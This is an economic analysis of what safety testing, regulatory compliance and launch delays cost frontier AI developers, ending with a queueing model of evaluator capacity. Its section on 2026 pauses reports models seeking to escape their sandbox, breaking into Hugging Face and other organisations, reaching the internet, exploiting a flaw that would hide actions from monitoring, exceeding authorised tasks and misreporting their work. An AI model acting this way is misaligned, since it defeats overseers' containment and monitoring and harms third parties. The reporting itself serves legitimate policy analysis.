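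Many activities have both commercial and safety uses, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a safety cost. Testing whether an agent can finish a long engineering project alone measures a risk, but it also shows the sales team what the product can do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses the same difficulty in deciding what should count towards a legal threshold. Its proposal would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for national security risks, so that this work doesn't push them over a threshold sooner. To claim the exemption, a developer would have to show in an auditable, itemised report that the work did not also make the model more capable. These reports would give outsiders much of what they need to estimate the cost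 of testing.

A developer may also bear safety costs that don't appear in any testing budget. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If the company did this on its own judgement, the delay was a safety cost but not a compliance cost. Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, which is a reason not to infer those costs from what the company tells investors.

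### Official estimates and their weaknesses

Governments usually estimate the burden of a new rule in hours of work. The US estimate most relevant to frontier AI is for a rule proposed under President Biden's executive order on AI by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The rule would have required developers of advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies.

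*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the estimated 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists use for lawyers, that is about $33,500 a company. Rinehart wrote the article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Two technology trade groups, including CCIA, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of Pundi X, a firm that helps shops take payment in cryptocurrency, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, which is 17 to 24 times as much, but she does not run a frontier developer. The estimate covers reporting, which is a small part of the cost of a testing programme.

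Rinehart also examines California's privacy rules. They require businesses to write a risk assessment when their use of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' privacy, and to send the state a short version every year. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists estimated that this would take 120 hours of work in the first year, which costs $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. They expected it to take 18 to 36 hours in each later year.

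To check these numbers, Rinehart asked three language models to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to the rules and estimate the hours.

| Rule (first year) | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 hours | 400–580 hours | 90–250 hours |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 450–730 hours | 80–300 hours |
| Federal reporting rule, per company | 333 hours | 1,140 (Claude) and 380 (Grok) | 280 hours |

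He concludes that official estimates are probably too low. The models' estimates of the work in later years do exceed California's. Their first-year estimates are much more mixed. ChatGPT's ranges include the official figures or fall partly below them, and its estimate for the federal rule is lower than the bureau's.

Both sets of numbers are estimates. The economists relied on conversations and their own judgement about companies that had not yet done the work. The language models also had no time sheets or invoices from those companies, and agreement between two models is weak confirmation because developers train them on much of the same text. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". To measure the burden, someone would have to record the hours that a sample of companies worked on the rule and subtract those they would have worked anyway.

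Federal agencies' estimates have been both too low and too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 of them. It found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. For 76 of the 200, the agency had not converted the hours into money.

A large total cost for AI regulation can be compatible with a negligible cost for a frontier developer. California's privacy rules, which were not written for frontier developers, could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. If all of them had to comply, the risk assessments would cost $354 million in the first year, or less than $7,000 per business. Even a company that needed 580 hours, the top of the estimated range, and paid consultants $148 an hour would spend only about $86,000.

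Rinehart's own long-term totals are also doubtful. Using the state's figures, he estimates that the risk assessments would cost $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But the state's figures are $207 million for the first year (the average of three scenarios) and at most $62 million for each year after that, which add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years before discounting.

For Europe, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. This figure is of little use for estimating the cost of compliance for frontier models. The Commission published its impact assessment in 2021, before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models, and a company assessing a recruitment tool doesn't have to test whether the tool can help someone build a weapon.

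### What it costs to build a model

Estimates of building costs are better, though most still come from outsiders. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run in dollars from the number of operations:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. For the Nvidia H800, a chip that Chinese developers use, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% in the main part of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

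This formula gives a cost of about $120 million to $560 million, depending on the assumptions, for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the three state laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates around $100 million, based on earlier work by Epoch AI. American developers can use chips with faster memory and connections than the H800, so their costs are probably towards the lower end. A run of 10²⁵ operations, where the full EU duties begin, costs a tenth as much, or roughly $10 million to $56 million.

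*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The paper also estimates, based partly on a consultancy's claim, that the training programmes of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

Final runs account for only a small share of R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went on final runs for models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's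 $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, each over twelve months. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on one video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

The reported cost of building a model can change greatly depending on what the developer includes. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training a stronger model from which DeepSeek-V3 had learned. A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold has a reason to count narrowly. A narrow count would also make testing look much more expensive relative to development, which helps anyone arguing that a rule costs too much.

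Epoch AI used press reports from late 2025 to estimate Anthropic's expenses for that year at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Anthropic's prospectus has since given total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure of all kinds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Most of the difference is in non-computing expenses, which Epoch estimated at $2.9 billion but were actually $5.32 billion.

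Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. It spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter alone, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports operating expenses of $34.5 billion for the first nine months, including $18.8 billion for computing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

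### How the comparison changes the answer

A hypothetical testing budget of $50 million a year would cover about 50 people at $1 million each, or a smaller team plus its computing and outside contracts. A rule might add closer to $5 million for a company that already tests its models. Costs would reach $500 million only with something like company-wide security or filters on every request.

| Compared with | Amount | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
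|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $500 million | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Anthropic's expenses, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $9.7 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 (prospectus) | $12.65 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, January to September 2026 | $34.5 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
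| MiniMax's R&D compute, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 3.5% | 35% | 355% |

If a rule costs a company $50 million, an opponent could accurately say that it adds a tenth to the cost of training, while a supporter could just as accurately say that it adds less than half a percent to the company's expenses.

The cost of testing is probably best compared with everything a company spends on research and development in the same year, including staff. The other comparisons each have a weakness. Final training runs are a fair basis only if the testing bill covers just the models from those runs, but developers also test many versions they never release. R&D compute excludes salaries, so a testing bill made up mostly of salaries looks larger beside it than beside the whole research budget. Total expenses include the costs of serving customers and paying sales partners, which rise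 with sales, so testing would look cheaper after a good year even if the tests stayed the same.

Testing's share of computing spending also depends heavily on the year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and was spending close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A $50 million testing bill would have been 11.5% of computing spending in 2023 and about 0.1% at the 2026 rate. Testing costs have probably risen too, because agents now attempt longer tasks and developers release models more often, but they would have had to grow about ninetyfold in under three years to keep the same share.

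For the largest developers, even a $50 million testing programme is a small expense, and rules account for only part of it. That amount is unlikely to threaten their ability to build models. But a developer choosing between two otherwise equal sites might still pick the one that let it avoid even a 0.1% cost.

### Smaller developers just above a threshold

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for every company. A safety framework takes about as much legal work for a developer with one model and 300 employees as for one with 5,000, and a set of biology tests costs as much to design for a small model as for a large one. These fixed costs take a larger share of a small developer's budget. Other costs, such as running filters on every request, grow with the business.

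Suppose a rule costs every developer $4 million a year plus 1% of its R&D compute spending. A company the size of OpenAI in 2024 would pay $54 million, or 1.1% of its R&D compute spending. MiniMax would pay $5.4 million, or 3.8%. MiniMax's share would be more than three times as large because the $4 million is the same for both companies.

The state laws spare small companies most of these costs by applying the heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue. By Epoch's figures, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025 and Z.ai had $27 million in the first half of that year, both far below the threshold. If the heavier duties cost $5 million, a company with $510 million in revenue would spend about 1% of it on them. That is noticeable, but it's unlikely to make the company turn away customers to stay below the threshold.

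The EU's full duties have no such revenue test. They begin at 10²⁵ operations, so they can apply to a company whose final training run cost between $10 million and $56 million. A testing bill of $5 million would add between 9% and 50% to the cost of that run. The same bill would be a much smaller share of the company's total spending on R&D compute, perhaps 2% to 4% for a developer like Z.ai or MiniMax. That is still a real cost for a company of this size, whereas safety testing plausibly costs Anthropic or OpenAI almost nothing by comparison.

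Such a company could also train a slightly smaller model. If it planned a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, cutting the run by a little over 9% would bring it below the threshold. The company would then avoid the cost of the extra duties, unless the AI Office designated the model anyway, and the loss in quality might be small. A company planning a run ten times the threshold would have to cut nine-tenths of the training. If developers respond this way, there should be an unusual number of models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations, but no change in where developers train them.

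For companies that adapt someone else's model, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting fine-tuning towards a threshold only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that much fine-tuning would cost more than $15 million. Few university groups or small firms could afford this, so most would stay outside the rule even if they worked with a very capable model.

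As chips get cheaper, the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations will include companies with smaller budgets, and fixed compliance costs will take up a larger share of those budgets. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations and perhaps stay below the threshold. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions to train.

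Shared tests could also lower the fixed cost of testing. If a public institute or a group of companies publishes a good set of tests, a small developer has to pay only for running them and interpreting the results. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that software will have to take over much of the checking, because human experts can't keep up with systems that grow and change so quickly. Many users could share the cost of developing such software, but it would help least with the expensive work of finding out whether a new model can do something dangerous that no existing test covers.

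## What a delayed launch costs

A developer that waits for test results can lose more money than it spends on the tests, because a new model earns most while it is better than its rivals. That period is usually short. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before them, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. A developer that launched 30 days late would lose about 60% of a seven-week lead if its rivals kept to their own dates.

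Seven weeks probably understates how long a company stays ahead. Epoch treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months.

The leading models have similar scores. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer that waits a month gives up a little over one point. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A developer that held a model back for four months might have to compete with an open-weight model of similar ability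 that is free to download.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The new models added much less than that to its revenue, because many of the same customers would have kept paying for the older ones.

### The cost of a day

The cost of a delay depends on what the new model would have earned beyond the existing ones:

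delay cost = days × extra profit per day from the new model − profit on sales merely postponed

A sale is merely postponed if the customer still buys once the model is out.

Anthropic's run rate, its revenue scaled to a full year, was $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If a new model added 10% to that, it would bring in $4.7 billion a year, or $12.9 million a day. A 30-day delay would then forgo about $386 million, or $328 million in profit after deducting serving costs of roughly 15%. If a quarter of that profit is only postponed, the delay costs $246 million, almost five times the hypothetical $50 million a year for testing.

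The 10%, the 30 days and the quarter are assumptions. The 10% matters most and is hard to check, because Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth any one model caused.

| Revenue the new model adds | 14 days' delay | 30 days' delay | 90 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $36 million | $77 million | $232 million |
| 5% | $90 million | $193 million | $579 million |
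| 10% | $180 million | $386 million | $1.16 billion |
| 20% | $361 million | $773 million | $2.32 billion |

These amounts are revenue, before subtracting serving costs and sales that are only postponed. After the same deductions as above, a 30-day delay to a model that adds 2% to revenue costs about $49 million, roughly as much as a year of testing. For a company of Anthropic's size, a month's delay costs more than the tests unless the new model adds very little revenue.

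For a small developer, though, testing can cost more than a delay. MiniMax was earning about $71 million a year in revenue in 2025. If a new model added 10% to that, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $600,000 in revenue, far less than a $5 million testing bill.

Applying a company's overall profit margin to the lost revenue would understate the cost of a delay. That margin is what remains after research, salaries and rented chips, and Anthropic pays for most of these whether or not it launches a model on time. Its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, as Mowshowitz notes, so $386 million of revenue would yield only $42 million of profit. Anthropic's shortage of computing is a better reason to lower the estimate. If its chips are busy anyway, a new model earns extra only to the extent that customers pay more for the same computing.

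The more easily customers can switch, the more sales a delay loses rather than postpones. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that Anthropic's coding tool is built so deeply into its customers' working processes that they won't drop it whenever a rival has a better model. Such customers would mostly wait out a delay. But Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models losing ground to OpenAI's. The company still grew, so the slowdown suggests that customers were mostly giving new work to competitors rather than leaving.

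The first days of a delay are also likely to cost more than later ones. Suppose a model would raise revenue by 10% during the seven weeks it leads and by 4% after that, and that delaying it wouldn't change when rival models or its own successor are released. A 60-day delay would lose 49 days of the 10% gain and 11 days of the 4% gain, for a total of $688 million, compared with $773 million if the gain were 10% for all 60 days.

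If a rule makes every rival wait the same 30 days, the developer's model stays ahead for just as long, and the developer loses only what customers would have spent on better models during the wait. A company that waits alone also loses customers to rivals that don't. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as drawing this distinction in its prospectus, since the company will let outside evaluators work inside it on its own initiative but wants other measures to slow development to apply across the industry. A delay in one market costs only that market's share of what a delay everywhere would cost. If a fifth of the new model's sales were in the EU, launching 30 days late there would forgo $77 million, compared with $386 million for the same delay everywhere.

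### How long testing holds up a launch

Six weeks of testing need not delay a launch by six weeks, because developers can test a model while they finish it. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, outside testers had early versions of the o1 series from early August to mid-September 2024, while OpenAI continued training the models and working on their safeguards. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini that September, so the testing overlapped almost entirely with work that had to happen anyway. Outside testers received early versions of the full o1 from October, and OpenAI released that model in December.

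Tests of an early version can miss problems in the version customers get. If training continues, the final model may have abilities that the testers never saw, and a safeguard added late may fail in new ways. Developers therefore have to repeat some tests. In a hypothetical schedule, outside tests take 42 days, 30 of which overlap with training, so they delay the launch by 12 days. If the testers find a flaw that takes 10 days to fix and 14 days to retest, the total delay is 36 days.

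Some problems appear only when people work with a model for a long time. OpenAI says that one model, which could work towards a goal for long periods, often looked for ways out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it ran) in situations where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Staff needed time to notice this behaviour, and more computing power would not have replaced that time.

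Developers have sometimes waited much longer than six weeks, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. At the time, developers had few established tests, and the leading model could stay ahead for a year.

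A review period with a fixed limit, such as the federal scheme's 30 days, is easier to plan around. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). A developer may lose no time if it hands over a nearly finished model while it completes its own tests, but it loses up to 30 days if it waits until everything else is ready. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive, told TechTarget that he expects large companies to cope with the wait more easily because they have more resources and more mature security programmes.

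Uncertainty about how long approval will take adds a further cost. If approval takes either 10 or 50 days with equal probability, the average is 30, but a company that has to announce a launch date in advance must allow for 50. At $12.9 million a day, the company would forgo $258 million in revenue over those 20 extra days. A shortage of qualified testers creates the same kind of uncertainty, because a developer cannot be sure when testing will start.

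### Delays that developers chose in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back training, internal use and releases several times in 2026, though no legal order required it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also based the decision on early evidence that the coming GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework.

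OpenAI also began to monitor its most capable models more closely. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the models themselves use, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. For every $1 billion of computing the models use, monitoring would cost another $200 million, far more than a typical set of tests.

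OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws.

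OpenAI may not have found every flaw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

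During the September pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off, because the model had also become more persistent at hard tasks. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only what the newer version would have added. By late October Mowshowitz was already anticipating a 6.2 version.

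Anthropic's longest delay of the year was probably for Mythos, which it kept from general release from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. If Mythos would have added 10% to revenue, the four-month delay would have cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion at the May run rate. Anthropic limited the loss by offering the model to selected organisations from April.

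In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. By the end of August it had halted outside tests of the models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced larger steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. It may wait longer if its security and safeguards are not good enough by then.

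The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, and has set no end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling such decisions "costly delays". If the later start of training delays the next launch by six weeks, and that model would have raised revenue by 10%, Anthropic would lose about $770 million in revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. It can recover part of that by using the idle chips to serve customers.

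Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though it exempts safety and security research. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let the regulator extend it. These waits slow the next model rather than the launch of the current one.

Tech Trenches doubts how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had also told investors in October about the delay, and it kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. The post concedes that there was some real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus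 carries legal risk.

Even allowing for these doubts, the two companies accepted delays that could plausibly have cost them hundreds of millions of dollars each, so they could very probably afford a 30-day review. But a developer that delays a launch voluntarily has found or expects a problem, and it can choose a time when the delay will cost it little, such as just after another launch. A legal waiting period would apply to every covered model, even if the developer saw nothing wrong with it. Anthropic also benefited from its pause, because it used part of the time to protect its weights from theft.

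Moving would not have helped either company avoid these delays, since they came from its own decisions.

### The cost of launching too early

A launch that goes wrong can cost more than a delay. Waiting pays for the developer if

delay cost < reduction in the chance of an incident × what the incident would cost the developer

If an incident would cost the developer $5 billion in damages, repairs and lost business, the $246 million delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that incident by more than about 5 percentage points. Both the cost of the incident and the reduction in its likelihood are hard to estimate, which is one reason careful people at the same company can disagree about a launch date.

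A developer whose model harms people could owe large damages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic warned investors that people harmed by its models could sue it and that its insurance might not be adequate. Amodei proposes that a company that follows every AI rule should still be liable for harm it causes through negligence. Under such a law, a developer would still have reason to delay a launch after its model passed a required test.

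A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although customers who built products on it then have to switch to another, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as the reason for postponing the company's open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, so the extra testing delayed it by only a few weeks.

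Customers may also leave of their own accord. If OpenAI had put GPT-6.1 Astra into its coding tool as planned, the model might have changed a client's files without permission and then misdescribed what it had done. A business that discovered this would have good reason to try a competitor.

However, holding back a release does not prevent incidents during training and testing. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so only better containment or a pause in development would have lowered that risk. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

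Other people often bear much of the loss from an incident. If an incident does $5 billion of damage and the developer pays only $1 billion of it, the same $246 million delay is worthwhile for the developer only if it cuts the chance of the incident by about 25 percentage points. For society as a whole, a cut of about 5 points would be enough. A legal waiting period would matter most when the cut falls between these two figures, because the delay is then worth its cost to society but not to the developer. The developer would then also have a reason to launch first in a market without the rule.

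## Why a small number of evaluators matters

A required test can delay a launch by much longer than the test takes if no qualified evaluator is free to start it. Only a few organisations have both the skill to test a frontier model and access to one before release, and they mostly work with the same few developers.

### Who does the testing

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests models before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The American body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently.

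Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR measures the length of tasks that models can finish by themselves and studies whether developers could lose control of the agents they use internally. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, has models attempt attacks in simulated computer networks.

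| Evaluator | Country and type | Speciality | Staff and money | Developers it has worked with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK, government | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards, influence on people | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| CAISSI | US, government | National security risks, Chinese models | Less than a third of AISI's staff; about $15 million in 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
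| METR | US, non-profit | Working without supervision, loss of control | About $71 million pledged in six months | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | UK, company with a public mission | Scheming, sabotage | Offices in London, San Francisco and Washington | Meta, OpenAI |
| Irregular | Israel, company | Hacking | $80 million raised in September 2025 | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times the funding of the American centre, while the Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million for 2026, and the think tank IFP adds half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years.

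ExecutiveGov reported that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, an average of fewer than 20 a year since it began in 2023.

AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, a second-hand source, reports METR's pledges. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports Irregular's funding. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark.

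Other groups do similar work, including Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI agents, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed institutes like Britain's. But when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

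### Why new evaluators find it hard to enter

Evaluators recruit from the same small group of researchers as the developers, who pay far more. AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. IFP estimates that a technical employee at the American centre costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, the centre's $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that the organisation competes directly with the developers for staff because it has to follow their increasingly complex safety arguments.

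Many people with the right experience have worked for a developer, which can count against them. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the American centre. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

Some tests also require security clearance. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the agreements the American centre announced with these companies in May 2026 provide for testing in classified environments. A private company that wants to do some of this testing needs cleared staff and secure rooms. Clearance can take months, and most foreign researchers cannot get it.

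Computing is a growing expense in safety testing because a model may fail a hacking task on a small budget but complete it when given longer to work. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can therefore understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

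Test materials can be expensive too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 of them for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million before the test was run on any model.

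An evaluator with money and skill still needs access to the model, which the developer controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators in late 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. A new evaluator struggles to prove that it can handle an unreleased model safely because no developer has yet trusted it with one.

New York's testing programme, which Governor Hochul launched in November 2026, has the same difficulty. It has more than 80 scientists and can use the state's $500 million computing partnership, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore adds little capacity for testing models before release.

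Even established testers may not get all the information they need. AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development methods, but The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both accounts could be partly right, because an evaluator may know some of a developer's methods without knowing how it trained a particular model.

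### How a queue forms

Suppose one team can complete 26 evaluations a year, or one every two weeks on average. That is a realistic pace, since a job advertisement from Apollo Research promised its new engineer evaluation campaigns "every couple of weeks". A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a developer's request to the team's result:

time in system = 1 ÷ (capacity − demand)

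Capacity and demand are measured in evaluations per year, so the result is in years. With 20 requests a year, the average time is one-sixth of a year, or about 9 weeks. With 24 requests, it is half a year.

| Requests a year | Average time to a result | Of which waiting for the test to start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 22 | 13 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 24 | 26 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 25 | 52 weeks | 50 weeks |

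When demand rises by a fifth, from 20 to 24 requests a year, the time to a result triples. Each test still takes two weeks, and the team still has some idle time over the year. The delay grows because requests arrive at irregular intervals. If three developers ask in the same week, the third waits for two other tests, and a team with little spare time needs months to catch up.

The formula assumes that one team tests one model at a time, in order of arrival, that requests arrive at random, and that no developer gives up waiting. It also assumes that many tests take less than two weeks and some take much longer. The results are long-run averages, so a new team would not start with a 26-week queue. With 26 or more requests a year, the queue would keep growing and there would be no stable average.

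Some of these assumptions overstate the problem. If every test took exactly two weeks, the average time with 24 requests would be 14 weeks instead of 26. Developers can also book a test before their model is ready. But rivals often launch at about the same time, which produces longer queues than random arrivals would. The formula also treats all testers as interchangeable, but a biology team with a free slot can't help a developer that needs a test for scheming.

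A little spare capacity can therefore shorten the wait considerably. If the team grew enough to complete 30 evaluations a year instead of 26, the average time with 24 requests a year would fall from 26 weeks to about 9.

### Longer waits or shorter tests

The shortage's effect on a launch depends on whether the developer may release the model without the evaluator's result. A mandatory gate forbids release until an approved evaluator has finished, so the shortage delays the launch. The delay is 17 weeks longer with 24 requests than with 20. If the new model would have added $12.9 million a day in revenue, as in the earlier example, those extra weeks would cost the developer more than $1.5 billion, minus whatever it saved by testing during training.

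When testing is voluntary, the developer can keep its launch date, so a shortage of evaluators leaves less time for testing. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access to a model four weeks before launch, but the evaluator spends the first three weeks testing another model. If the developer launches on schedule, the evaluator has one week for the test.

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with limits on how much each can use it, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have.

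These accounts show that some tests have become very short, but Axios doesn't report how many. A shortage of evaluators may not be the cause, since a developer in a hurry could allow only three days even if plenty of evaluators were available. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the windows are short and access is limited because testing is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. If he is right, hiring more evaluators would help less than giving the existing ones a legal right to enough time.

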